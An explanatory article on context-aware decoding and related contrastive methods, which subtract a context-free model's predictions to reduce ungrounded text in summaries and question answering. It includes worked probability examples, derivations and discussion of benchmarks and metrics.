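# Contrastive decoding against a context-free model: PMI and context-aware decoding for suppressing ungrounded text

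## How a language model picks words, and what it means for text to be ungrounded

Context-aware decoding (CAD) is a method for keeping a language model to the material a user gives it, such as a news article to summarise or a passage that contains the answer to a question. The model predicts each next word twice, once with the material in its prompt and once without, and CAD lowers the scores of words that were already likely without it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Trusting Your Evidence*. A year earlier, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) tried a closely related method on news summaries in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. In their survey *Beyond Tokens*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) classify CAD as a type of contrastive decoding, a group of methods that choose words by the difference between two sets of predictions.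 CAD doesn't change the model's training, only decoding, the last step, which turns predictions into text.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the problem by giving LLaMA, a language model from 2023, a document with the sentence "Argentina won the FIFA World Cups in 1978, 1986 and 2022" and asking how many World Cups Argentina had won. The model answered "Two". They attribute this partly to the model having learned the older count from outdated training data, which the document was not enough to override.

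### From scores to words

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. For every token in that vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

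p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary for the Argentina question had only three tokens, with invented logits of 1.61 for "Two", 1.39 for "Three" and 0 for "Four". The exponentials round to 5, 4 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Adding the same amount to all three logits would multiply every exponential by the same factor and leave the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

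The model adds one token to the text and then repeats the calculation with the longer text as input. The probability of a complete answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it. Early tokens can strongly affect the rest of the answer because the model chooses every later token based on them.

The softmax gives each token a probability, and a decoding method then picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, which here is "Two". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "Three" would come up four times in ten. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Two" rises to 0.60 and that of "Four" falls to 0.02, while temperatures above 1 bring the three probabilities closer together. Top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case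 of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced as nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, that set excludes "Four".

Cutting off the tail matters because the small chance of drawing an implausible token at each step adds up over a long text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives an example in which implausible tokens share 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, pure sampling is then almost certain to draw at least one, and the model conditions every later token on that mistake.

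Beam search keeps several partial texts at once, extends each by a token, and retains the most probable few, so it can find a likely sentence that opens with a less likely word. Chat systems had largely abandoned it by 2026, according to Aboulalaâ, but van der Poel and colleagues used it to generate their summaries. Shi and colleagues used greedy decoding for questions and top-p sampling with p = 0.9 for summaries.

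No step in this process checks a token against the facts. Training fits the model to the text in its corpus, so high probability means, in Aboulalaâ's phrase, "typical, not correct".

### Context, query and prior

The model's input has three parts. The context (c) is the material the output should be based on, here the article about Argentina. The query (x) is the question or instruction, here "How many World Cups have Argentina won?" The text so far is the answer tokens the model has already produced.

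The with-context run gives p_c, the model's distribution over the next token given the context, the query and the text so far. The context-free run gives p_0, its distribution given only the query and the text so far. This second distribution estimates the prior, which is what the model predicts from its training alone.

Suppose the probabilities above, 0.5 for "Two", 0.4 for "Three" and 0.1 for "Four", came from the with-context run, and that the context-free run gives the same words 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The article has then quadrupled the probability of "Three", but greedy decoding still writes "Two" because the model favored it so strongly without the article that it remains the most likely word.

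Two quantities describe such a pair of distributions, and several decoding rules use one or the other to decide when to intervene or how hard. Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. With natural logarithms, its maximum is 1.10 for three tokens and 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000. In the example, the context-free run has an entropy of 0.64 and the with-context run 0.94. The article has therefore made this imaginary model less certain, as one might expect when a document conflicts with the prior.

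Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. To calculate it, we first average the distributions, which here gives 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. For each run, we then take the expected logarithm of the ratio between that run's probabilities and the averaged ones. The divergence is the mean of the two results, 0.066. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides this by log 2, so that 0 means identical distributions and 1 means distributions with no token in common. On that scale the example comes to about 0.09. That is small for two runs that differ fourfold on the probability of "Three", but both rank "Two" first and give "Four" the same probability.

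### Supported by the context, or true in the world

"Hallucination" can mean that a text is unfaithful to its context or that it is factually wrong. An output is faithful if it contains only what the context supports, and factual if its claims about the world are true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguished the two in a large human evaluation of news summaries, and the terms have largely remained in use.

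The Argentina article shows that an answer can be faithful without being true, and true without being faithful. "Three" is faithful, even though the quoted sentence lists years and never gives the total, because Maynez and colleagues count anything a reader can infer from the document as supported. It is also still true, since La Arena's *Cómo quedó el listado de campeones del mundo* (2026) lists Argentina's titles as 1978, 1986 and 2022. "Two" is neither faithful nor true. A newer model might answer "Three" and add that Argentina lost the 2026 final to Spain. That is true, and PBS News' *PHOTOS* (2026) gives the score as 1-0. But the article stops at 2022, so the added tokens are ungrounded, meaning that the context does not support their content, whether or not it is true. If someone edited the article to credit Argentina with five titles, "Five" would be faithful but false.

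*Factored Verification* (2023), which detects hallucinations in summaries of academic papers, uses the same criterion. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the supplied source does not support it, even if another source would.

True but ungrounded content is common. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, describe an article that mentions only "Mr Juncker", which the summarisation model BART turned into "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are correct, but neither appears in the article. Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in 800 BART summaries. The article supported 67.7% of them. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, and 14.8% were unsupported and labelled non-factual, which included entities that a web search could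 neither confirm nor refute.

So about half of the unsupported entities were true, whereas Maynez and colleagues had reported that over 90% of their best system's hallucinations were erroneous. The studies used different models, but much of the gap probably comes from what each one judged. Maynez and colleagues' annotators counted a summary as factual only if all the information in it was correct, so one wrong name was enough to fail it, while Cao and colleagues judged each entity separately.

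Whether true additions are a fault depends on the task. Maynez and colleagues accept them when they improve a summary, and note that researchers had reached no consensus on the point. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also says they can improve a summary. But a decoding rule that compares a run that includes the article to one that doesn't cannot check claims against the world, so it has no direct way to exempt "European Commission President" for being correct.

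Maynez and colleagues also sort hallucinations by where the material comes from. An extrinsic hallucination adds something absent from the source. One system, summarising an article about the politician Zac Goldsmith, called him "Nigel". An intrinsic hallucination misuses what the source contains. Another system described Sadiq Khan, whom the article names as Goldsmith's likely rival, as a former mayor of London. The difference affects which errors subtraction can fix. "Nigel" presumably came from the prior, but an intrinsic error rearranges words that the article supplied, and a comparison with the context-free run may well favour those words.

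### The test beds

Five English text datasets come up again and again in the evidence on CAD.

- XSum, from Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.
- CNN-DM pairs articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with longer summaries, which average 56 tokens for articles of 781, by the count in *Get To The Point* (2017).
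- NQ, or Natural Questions, consists of real queries to Google's search engine, which annotators answered from a Wikipedia page, as Redfield, Epstein and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, describe. In tests of CAD the model gets a supporting passage along with the question.
- NQ-Swap takes NQ questions whose answer is a named entity and replaces that entity throughout the passage with another one, following the method of *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). The replacement counts as the right answer.
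- MemoTrap asks for a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar ending, for instance "Better late than" followed by "early". Here the instruction about the ending is the context, and the opening of the proverb is the query.

NQ-Swap and MemoTrap reward a model for following its context even when the context conflicts with truth or habit. A model that ignored its prior entirely would do well on both, so a high score is little evidence of how a model would handle a passage that is wrong by accident.

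XSum's summaries are the introductory sentences that journalists wrote for their articles, and journalists know things that the rest of the article leaves out. Narayan and colleagues found that 36% of the words in XSum summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 17% for CNN and for the Daily Mail. New words can be paraphrase, but Maynez and colleagues checked 500 of the human-written summaries and found unsupported content in 76.9% of them, so a model trained on XSum partly learns to add such content.

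### The measures and their weak points

Exact match, the usual score for question answering, is the percentage of outputs that match a reference answer word for word, so a correct answer of the wrong length counts as wrong. Jiang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B a passage stating which country has the most pyramids and asked it to name the country. The reference answer was "Sudan". Under a strong subtraction, the model began "Sudan has the most pyramids of any country in the world" and kept going, so the output scored zero. A fall in exact match can therefore mean that the model got the fact wrong or only that it failed to stop.

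The standard score for summaries is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the output shares, in order, with a human-written reference, and doesn't take the article into account. Maynez and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.16 between ROUGE-L and human judgments of faithfulness. One summary of the Goldsmith article said that a nonexistent Conservative MP called "Zac Goldwin" was seeking to become Labour's candidate for mayor, yet it scored 36.4, higher than the average of any of the five systems in the study. XSum's references also contain unsupported material, so a decoder that stopped adding such material could become more faithful but score lower on ROUGE-L.

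Learned faithfulness scores, such as FactKB and AlignScore, try to do better by using a second model that reads the source and the output and rates how well the source supports the output. Shi and colleagues chose FactKB because it had correlated highly with human judgment on XSum and CNN-DM. FactCC, a related earlier score, gives each sentence only a yes or a no, so it cannot tell a mild paraphrase from a complete fabrication, as *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) points out.

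The main weakness of such scores is that a system can do well on them by copying the source. Maynez and colleagues tested an entailment classifier, which judges whether one text follows from another. Its scores had a correlation of 0.43 with human judgments of faithfulness, which is far better than ROUGE-L but still only moderate. They also warned that a system could get a top score without summarising anything by copying the first sentence of an article, since that sentence always follows from the article. The same concern applies to any score computed only from the source and output, and it is relevant to CAD because CAD is designed to push text towards the document. Maynez and colleagues advise pairing an entailment score with a reference-based measure such as ROUGE.

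## How subtracting the context-free prediction changes token probabilities

Greedy decoding doesn't account for how much the context changed each token's probability, which is why it still produced "Two" in the Argentina example. CAD and related methods include that change in each token's score. They differ mainly in how much weight they give it, and each can be derived from another in a few lines of algebra.

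### From mutual information to CAD

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. For a next token y and the context c it is

PMI(y; c) = log [ p(y, c) / (p(y) · p(c)) ]

where every probability is conditional on the query and the text so far. The joint probability p(y, c) equals p(y | c) · p(c), so p(c) cancels and leaves a difference between the two runs:

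PMI(y; c) = log p_c(y) − log p_0(y)

With natural logarithms, "Three" has a PMI of log(0.4 / 0.1) = 1.39 and "Two" has a PMI of log(0.5 / 0.8) = −0.47. A positive value means the article made the token more likely.

By Bayes' rule, the same ratio p_c(y) / p_0(y) also equals p(c | y) / p(c). If someone sees only the question and the answer "Three", the ratio of 4 means they should think it four times as likely as before they saw the answer that whoever answered had this article.

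The simplest rule would pick the token with the highest PMI. But PMI takes no account of how likely a token is in the end. A token that the article lifts from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a higher PMI than "Three". When van der Poel and colleagues switched entirely to PMI for their XSum summaries, ROUGE-L fell by 3.13%. A weight λ between 0 and 1 softens the subtraction:

score(y) = log p_c(y) − λ · log p_0(y)

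At λ = 0 this is ordinary decoding with the context, and at λ = 1 it is pure PMI.

Shi and colleagues build CAD from the other end. They start with the with-context distribution and multiply each probability by the ratio p_c / p_0 raised to a power α, the strength:

q(y) ∝ p_c(y) · [p_c(y) / p_0(y)]^α = p_c(y)^(1+α) / p_0(y)^α

The sign ∝ means that the products still need dividing by their total, so that they sum to one. In practice a program can skip the probabilities and work on logits. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a constant that is the same for the whole vocabulary, and the softmax ignores such constants. So the rule becomes

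q = softmax[(1 + α) · logit_c − α · logit_0]

CAD and the weighted score are closer than they look. Taking the factor 1 + α out of CAD's log-probability gives

(1 + α) · log p_c − α · log p_0 = (1 + α) · [log p_c − (α / (1 + α)) · log p_0]

The part in square brackets is the weighted score with λ = α / (1 + α). A strength of 0.5 therefore ranks tokens as λ = 1/3 does, and a strength of 1 ranks them as λ = 1/2 does. No finite strength gives pure PMI, which requires λ = 1. The two rules are interchangeable under greedy decoding but not under sampling, because the factor 1 + α in front acts like a temperature of 1 / (1 + α) and sharpens the distribution.

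### A worked example

Replacing "Four" in the earlier example with two other tokens shows what else the subtraction can do. One is "The", which might begin "The answer is three". The other is a noise token, such as a fragment of web-page code, that no sensible answer would contain. All the probabilities are invented.

| Token | p_c | p_0 | p_c / p_0 | PMI | CAD, α = 0.5 | CAD, α = 1 | CAD, α = 1.5 |
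|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.625 | −0.47 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Three | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| The | 0.09 | 0.0999 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| noise | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 | 4.61 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.74 |

At α = 0.5, the rule multiplies each with-context probability by the square root of its ratio. "Three" gets 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, "Two" gets 0.5 × 0.79 = 0.395, "The" gets 0.085, and the noise token gets 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. Dividing each by their total, 1.38, gives the probabilities in the table.

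"Three" overtakes "Two" where 0.4 × 4^α = 0.5 × 0.625^α, which is at α = log 1.25 / log 6.4, or about 0.12, so a small α is enough to correct this answer. The noise token needs a larger α to overtake the others because its starting probability is so low. It passes "The" at about 0.47, "Two" at 0.77 and "Three" at 1.15. Greedy decoding therefore writes "Three" for any α from 0.12 to 1.15, and the noise token above that. Pure PMI picks the noise token.

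Sampling runs into trouble at a lower α. At α = 1, it would draw the noise token one time in three. Top-p sampling, which is meant to cut off improbable tokens, doesn't always prevent this, because it filters tokens after the subtraction has raised the noise token's probability. With p = 0.9 and no subtraction, "Two" and "Three" together reach the threshold, so the noise token is excluded. At α = 0.5, they add up to only 0.87, so top-p also includes the next most probable token, which is now the noise token. Many versions of the rule therefore add a plausibility cut-off, which removes tokens with a low p_c before the subtraction.

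The ratio for "The" is close to 1, so having the article in context barely changes how likely the model is to produce it. At α = 1, its weight before rescaling drops only from 0.09 to 0.081. Its probability still falls from 0.09 to 0.03, because the weights of "Three" and the noise token have grown and the four probabilities must sum to 1.

### Where the formula came from

The subtraction was first used to make chatbots' replies less dull. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained neural networks on film subtitles and Twitter conversations. The networks tended to answer "I don't know" whatever the message was. When a user typed "what is your name", the model trained on subtitles ranked "I don't know" above "My name is Robert". Because "I don't know" is likely after any message, subtracting the probability it has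 without the message lowers its ranking. The idea of maximising mutual information came from speech recognition in the 1980s, and Li, Galley and colleagues added the weight λ.

"A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models" called the subtracted part an anti-language model. Subtracting it penalises fluent text along with generic text, so some replies came out ungrammatical. The paper argued that in theory this shouldn't happen while λ stays below 1, because log p_c should lower an ungrammatical reply's score more than the subtraction raises it. But in the worked example, the noise token has a log p_c of −4.6 and a log p_0 of −9.2, so the subtraction adds 9.2λ to its score, and it overtakes "Three" at λ ≈ 0.53. The paper's remedy was to apply the penalty only to the first few words of a reply, where it increases variety most, and to tune a separate term for length.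 On Twitter, the number of distinct word pairs per word generated then rose from 0.107 to 0.175, and BLEU, which measures overlap with human replies, rose from 4.31 to 4.86.

*Coherence boosting* (2021) applied a similar contrast to pretrained language models, between the full text so far and only its last few words. In one example, a speaker introduces herself as Natasha, the other speaker forgets her name, and she replies "Oh, you forgot already? My name is". Given the whole dialogue, the model assigned "Alex" a probability of 1.9% and "Natasha" 1.7%. Given only the end of it, the model assigned "Natasha" 0.0042%. Raising the full-context probability to the power 1.5 and the short-context one to the power −0.5, which is CAD's formula at α = 0.5, brought "Natasha" to 20.5%. In another example, the correct word, "metre", rose from thirteenth place to first.

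They also looked for the best weight on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. The best weight fell as models grew, from λ = 0.6 for the smallest GPT-2 to λ = 0.2 for the largest GPT-3, which correspond to CAD strengths of 1.5 and 0.25. They concluded that larger models make better use of distant text and so need less correction.

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) uses a different, weaker model for the second run. It subtracts the log-probabilities of an "amateur", such as OPT-125M, from those of an "expert" a hundred times larger, OPT-13B, the rationale being that faults like repetition are more pronounced in small models. With no weight on the subtraction, the method has the same weakness as pure PMI, because noise in very small probabilities can decide which token scores highest. This happened after one prompt, where the token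 "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the expert and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the amateur. The ratio of about 37,500 was higher than that of any sensible continuation.

In the coherence-boosting example, "metre" had a ratio of over 4,000 and was the right word, so a huge ratio can't by itself separate a good token from rubbish. The two tokens differ in their probability from the better-informed run, which is 0.6% for "metre" and three in a billion for "NetMessage". Li, Holtzman and colleagues introduced the plausibility cut-off for this reason. CAD has some protection even without a cut-off, because it also multiplies the ratio term by p_c. At α = 1, "NetMessage" would have a weight of only about 0.0001 before rescaling. The worked example is a harsher case, because its noise token has a probability of 1%, which is a lot for a token that makes no sense.

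Meanwhile, the same arithmetic had become standard in image generation. A diffusion model turns random pixels into a picture over many steps, and at each step a network predicts the noise to remove. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) trained one network to make this prediction with and without a label such as "malamute". They combined the two predictions as (1 + α) times the one with the label minus α times the one without it. Earlier work had needed a separate image classifier to push pictures towards their label. Under the Bayesian reading, the ratio between the two runs replaces that classifier, since it estimates how strongly a picture points to its label. Ho and Salimans warn that a classifier obtained this way may not be any good, especially when the underlying model is imperfect. The same concern applies to text, because the ratio measures evidence for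 the article only if p_0 is a fair average over all the articles that might have come with the question, and a language model run without an article may not predict that average.

In 2022, van der Poel and colleagues were the first to use the subtraction to make summaries more faithful. Shi and colleagues followed with CAD in May 2023, citing both the image work and coherence boosting. A month later, in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) adapted guidance from images to text and arrived at the same rule. They wanted models to follow prompts more closely in general, not only when given a document. With a setting equivalent to α = 0.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on LAMBADA rose from 73.6% to 81.3%.

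### One family of rules

Sanchez and colleagues write the rule as a movement from one run towards the other:

log q = log p_0 + w · (log p_c − log p_0) + constant

At w = 0 the result is the context-free run, at w = 1 it is the with-context run, and above 1 it goes past the with-context run in the same direction. Multiplying out gives w · log p_c − (w − 1) · log p_0, which is CAD with α = w − 1. In terms of probabilities, every rule so far belongs to the family

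q_w(y) ∝ p_0(y)^(1−w) · p_c(y)^w

Jiang and colleagues use this form to compare CAD with later rules that set a new w at every step. The papers use different symbols for their settings, and the meaning of a letter can change from paper to paper, so published values need converting.

| Rule | Setting in the original paper | Exponent w |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | α | 1 + α |
| Guidance for images | w | 1 + that w |
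| Guidance for text | γ | γ |
| Weighted PMI score | λ | 1 / (1 − λ), for the ranking only |
| Coherence boosting, when generating text | a negative weight α_k on the short context | 1 − α_k |
| Pure PMI | none | no finite value; the limit as w grows |

An image-guidance weight of 1.5 is thus a much stronger push than a text-guidance weight of 1.5.

The family also has a Bayesian interpretation. It can be written as p_0(y) · [p_c(y) / p_0(y)]^w, which starts from the prior and multiplies in the evidence from the article w times. Because independent pieces of evidence multiply, w = 2 treats one article as two independent articles that agree. If the with-context run already weighted the article properly, this would be double counting, and the best choice would be w = 1. The case for CAD therefore depends on the claim that models give their context too little weight.

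### What happens as the exponent rises

The log-probability of a token is log p_0(y) + w · PMI(y), plus a term that is the same for every token. Without that shared term, each token's log-probability plotted against w is a straight line that starts at log p_0(y) and has slope PMI(y). The most likely token at any w is the one with the highest line. As w increases, the most likely token can only be replaced by one with a higher PMI, so a token that has been replaced never becomes the most likely again. In the worked example, the most likely token changes from "Two" to "Three" and then to the noise token, in order of increasing PMI.

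For two tokens a and b, the difference between their lines is their log-odds, which is also linear in w:

log [q_w(a) / q_w(b)] = (1 − w) · ℓ_0 + w · ℓ_c

Here ℓ_0 is the logarithm of p_0(a) / p_0(b) and ℓ_c is the logarithm of p_c(a) / p_c(b). If the two differ, the preference between a and b reverses at a single point:

w* = −ℓ_0 / (ℓ_c − ℓ_0)

For "Three" against "Two", ℓ_0 is −2.08 and ℓ_c is −0.22, so the order reverses when one plus the strength equals 2.08 / 1.86 = 1.12. This matches the strength of 0.12 found above.

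Whether CAD can help depends on where this point falls. Under greedy decoding, a strength above zero can improve a step only if ordinary decoding with the context ranks a wrong token first. The right token must also have a higher PMI than the wrong one and overtake it at a strength below the chosen w, and no third token may rank first at w. In the Argentina example, which follows this pattern, both runs prefer "Two" but the article narrows the gap.

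Jiang and colleagues describe three other patterns. In the first, a wrong token ranks first without the article and the right token ranks first with it. The ranking reverses at a value of w between 0 and 1, so ordinary decoding is already correct and extrapolation only widens the margin. In the second, the right token ranks first without the article but a wrong one ranks first with it, and extrapolation makes the error worse. In the third, the right token ranks first in both runs. Mixing the runs is safe, but raising w above 1 can lose the right answer if the article raised another token's probability by a larger factor. Greedy decoding gains nothing from w above 1 in any of these three patterns. Jiang and colleagues state that correcting a wrong prior requires extrapolation, but by their own formula that holds only for the fourth pattern, in which the right token still doesn't rank first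 with the right article.

If the context is irrelevant, the two runs give the same distribution, every ratio is 1, and the rule changes nothing at any strength. Shi and colleagues describe this as a safeguard. It holds only if the runs agree across the whole vocabulary, because a token with a ratio of 1 can still lose probability through rescaling if other tokens' ratios differ. "The" is close to such a case.

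If p_0 gives every token the same probability, dividing by it doesn't change their order and leaves p_c(y)^w, which is ordinary decoding with the context at a temperature of 1 / w. Li, Holtzman and colleagues note that a uniform amateur likewise leaves only the expert's probabilities in contrastive decoding. With a flat p_0 and α = 1, the worked example would give "Two" 0.60, "Three" 0.38 and the noise token 0.0002. The wrong answer would gain probability and the noise token would almost vanish, whereas subtracting the example's actual context-free prediction at the same strength has the opposite effects.

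CAD applies this sharpening whatever p_0 is. When CAD does better than ordinary sampling, some of the gain may come from the lower effective temperature. Comparing CAD to with-context sampling at a temperature of 1 / (1 + α) would show how much.

### What the rule optimises

The family may look like one convenient formula among many, but Jiang and colleagues derive it from two optimisation problems. Both use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far a distribution q is from another distribution p:

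KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) · log [q(v) / p(v)]

It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows when q puts probability on tokens that p considers unlikely.

The result for interpolation answers the following question. Of all the distributions whose divergence from the with-context run is at most ε, which stays closest to the context-free run? The unique answer is q_w for some w between 0 and 1. To find it, one gives the constraint a multiplier μ and sets the derivative to zero, which yields

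(1 + μ) · log q = log p_0 + μ · log p_c + constant

Dividing by 1 + μ gives the family, with w = μ / (1 + μ). In the worked example, the divergence of the context-free run from the with-context run is 0.247. When ε is 0.247, the constraint has no effect and the solution is the context-free run. Lowering ε to 0 makes the solution equal the with-context run, and each value of ε in between corresponds to one value of w.

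Interpolated odds between any two tokens always lie between the odds in the two runs, but a token's interpolated probability can fall outside the range of its probabilities in those runs. Jiang and colleagues' description of interpolated values as always lying between those of the two runs is therefore true only of the odds. At w = 0.5, "The" has a probability of 0.102, which is higher than in either run. This happens because the runs give "The" fairly similar probabilities but differ on the rest, and this kind of interpolation favors tokens with similar probabilities in both runs.

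For extrapolation, the problem is to find the distribution that minimises

KL(q ‖ p_c) − η · KL(q ‖ p_0)

with η at least 0 and below 1. The first part keeps q near the with-context run and the second rewards distance from the context-free run. Again there is one solution, q_w with w = 1 / (1 − η). CAD at α = 0.5 corresponds to η = 1/3, and at α = 1 to η = 1/2. These are the values of λ that matched the same strengths earlier, and expanding the two divergences explains why. Minimising the expression is the same as maximising

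Σ q(v) · [log p_c(v) − η · log p_0(v)] + (1 − η) · H(q)

where H is entropy. The first part is the average weighted score, with η in the place of λ. The second is a bonus for keeping the distribution spread out, and it shrinks as η approaches 1. At that limit nothing holds the distribution back from putting all its probability on the token with the highest PMI, which in the worked example is noise.

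So CAD is the best rule for staying close to the with-context prediction and away from the context-free one, but the theorem doesn't justify that goal. Neither objective measures whether a token is true or whether the article supports it, and the second would push away from the context-free prediction just as hard if that prediction were correct.

### Why whole texts do not follow the ratio

Everything so far concerns a single step. A complete answer has many steps, and it is tempting to assume that the rule carries over, so that sampling with it produces whole texts in proportion to

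P_0(text)^(1−w) · P_c(text)^w

where P is the product of a text's token probabilities. Sanchez and colleagues make this assumption when they derive guidance for text. They multiply the adjusted token probabilities together and treat the result as proportional to the whole-text ratio. That passes over the rescaling at each step.

Write Z_t for the total by which the rule divides at step t. In the worked example it was 1.38 at α = 0.5 and is 2.99 at α = 1. The probability of sampling a text is then

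Q(text) = P_0(text)^(1−w) · P_c(text)^w / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_T)

Each Z_t depends on the tokens already written, so different texts have different divisors, whereas the whole-text rule would divide every text by the same number. The two rules agree only if the product of the Z_t is the same for every text. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves this for a single distribution raised to a power, and the same proof works for a ratio of two distributions.

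For w above 1, Z_t is at least 1, and it equals 1 only where the runs with and without the context give the same probabilities. This is because Z_t is the average of (p_c / p_0)^w under p_0. The ratio p_c / p_0 averages 1, and raising it to a power above 1 cannot lower that average. Sampling token by token therefore gives less weight than the whole-text ratio does to texts that include points where the context changes the token probabilities a lot.

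For example, suppose an answer is either "Two" or "They won" followed by "three" or "two", and treat "They won" as one token. The with-context and context-free runs both give each opening a probability of 0.5. After "They won", the with-context run gives "three" 0.8 and "two" 0.2, while the context-free run gives "three" 0.2 and "two" 0.8. With w = 2, the results are as follows.

| Answer | P_c | P_0 | Sampling token by token | Whole-text ratio |
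|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| They won three | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| They won two | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At the first step, the runs with and without the article give the same probabilities, so CAD leaves the two openings equally likely. Half the answers are then "Two", with no later tokens for CAD to correct. The whole-text ratio favours the opening "They won" because the article changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow it, but the first step's probabilities don't reflect that.

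*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes the same effect for temperature, which is the special case of a flat p_0. According to the paper, people commonly mistake low-temperature sampling for raising the probabilities of whole texts to a power. Low-temperature sampling gives more weight to openings with many continuations of mediocre probability, whereas raising whole-text probabilities to a power gives more weight to an opening with one very likely continuation.

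Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) had already made a similar correction for image generation. Their paper, *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, showed that guided diffusion doesn't sample from the corresponding ratio of image distributions under either of two standard samplers. Park, Jang and colleagues (2025) still make the mistake in *Progress by Pieces*, which cites the diffusion result but states the whole-image proportionality for models that build pictures token by token.

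The experiments are still valid because Sanchez and colleagues ran the token rule, which is correctly defined, and measured its gains. But the interpretation that guided sampling reweights complete texts by how probable they make the prompt is wrong. The two theorems of Jiang and colleagues also apply only to one step at a time, so they don't establish whether a finished answer is optimal.

Beam search adds up token scores. If those are weighted scores with a fixed λ and no rescaling, a finished text's total is exactly its whole-text score, log P_c − λ · log P_0. Beam search may still miss the highest-scoring text because it looks at only a few of the possible texts, and van der Poel and colleagues note that finding the true optimum is intractable. If a program instead adds up the logarithms of CAD's rescaled probabilities, the total also includes the Z_t terms, which can change which text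 scores highest.

Sampling from a whole-text distribution is possible. Karan and Du repeatedly pick a random point in a draft, regenerate everything after it, and accept or reject the new version according to the relative probabilities of the two. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) combines several models by growing many partial texts in parallel, reweighting them, and resampling in proportion to the weights. Either approach could in principle target the ratio behind CAD, but each needs many times the computation of a single answer. The answers also might not be more faithful, because a single noise token with a ratio of 100 raises the score of the whole text containing it. At w = 2, it multiplies that score by 10,000 relative to the context-free run.

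## What the context-free run contains and what it costs

A token's PMI depends on the context-free prompt as much as on the prompt with the context. Researchers have built the context-free run in at least seven ways for text, and for pictures they blur or remove the image. Whatever the two runs share affects both predictions and largely cancels out, so the decoding rule amplifies the effect of what differs between them.

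| Second run | Same in both runs | Predictions the subtraction lowers |
|---|---|---|
| A separate language model, no article | Text so far | Words that are common in the training corpus |
| Same model, document deleted | Query, text so far | Answers from memory |
| Same model, only the last prompt token kept | One token, text so far | Whatever usually follows such text, on any subject |
| Same model, only the last few tokens kept | The most recent words | What the recent words suggest by themselves |
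| A smaller model, given topic keywords | Keywords, text so far | Phrases typical of the topic |
| Same model, irrelevant passage | Query, prompt format, text so far | Answers the model gives with a useless passage |
| Same model and prompt, some attention heads off | The whole prompt, text so far | Whatever needs no copying from the document |

### From a separate model to a shorter prompt

van der Poel and colleagues trained a separate language model for the second run. It gets only the summary so far, with neither the article nor an instruction. They treat its probabilities as an average over all possible articles, which is what the Bayesian reading asks for. A model trained purely on summaries might come close to that average, but XSum's summaries were too few to train a good one, so they added the articles. Some of the ratio therefore reflects how summaries differ in style from articles,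 and some of it reflects errors that one network makes and the other doesn't. The two models must also share a vocabulary, so each of the two summarisers needed its own language model. With the subtraction active only where the summariser was uncertain, BART's ROUGE-L stayed at 0.372. One learned faithfulness score rose from 0.126 to 0.128 and another fell from 0.232 to 0.227.

CAD runs the same network with and without the context, so differences between networks don't affect the contrast. For XSum, Shi and colleagues keep the query "Summarize the article in one sentence. Summary:" in both runs, so the context-free run has to summarise an article that isn't there. A model without chat training will probably invent a plausible news summary, which is roughly the prior that CAD is meant to subtract. A chat model might ask for the missing article instead. Its p_0 for the first few words would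 then reflect that request and be a poor estimate of what the model would otherwise have made up. In Shi and colleagues' comparison with ordinary decoding from the full prompt, CAD raised LLaMA-13B's exact match on NQ-Swap from 11.7% to 36.7%.

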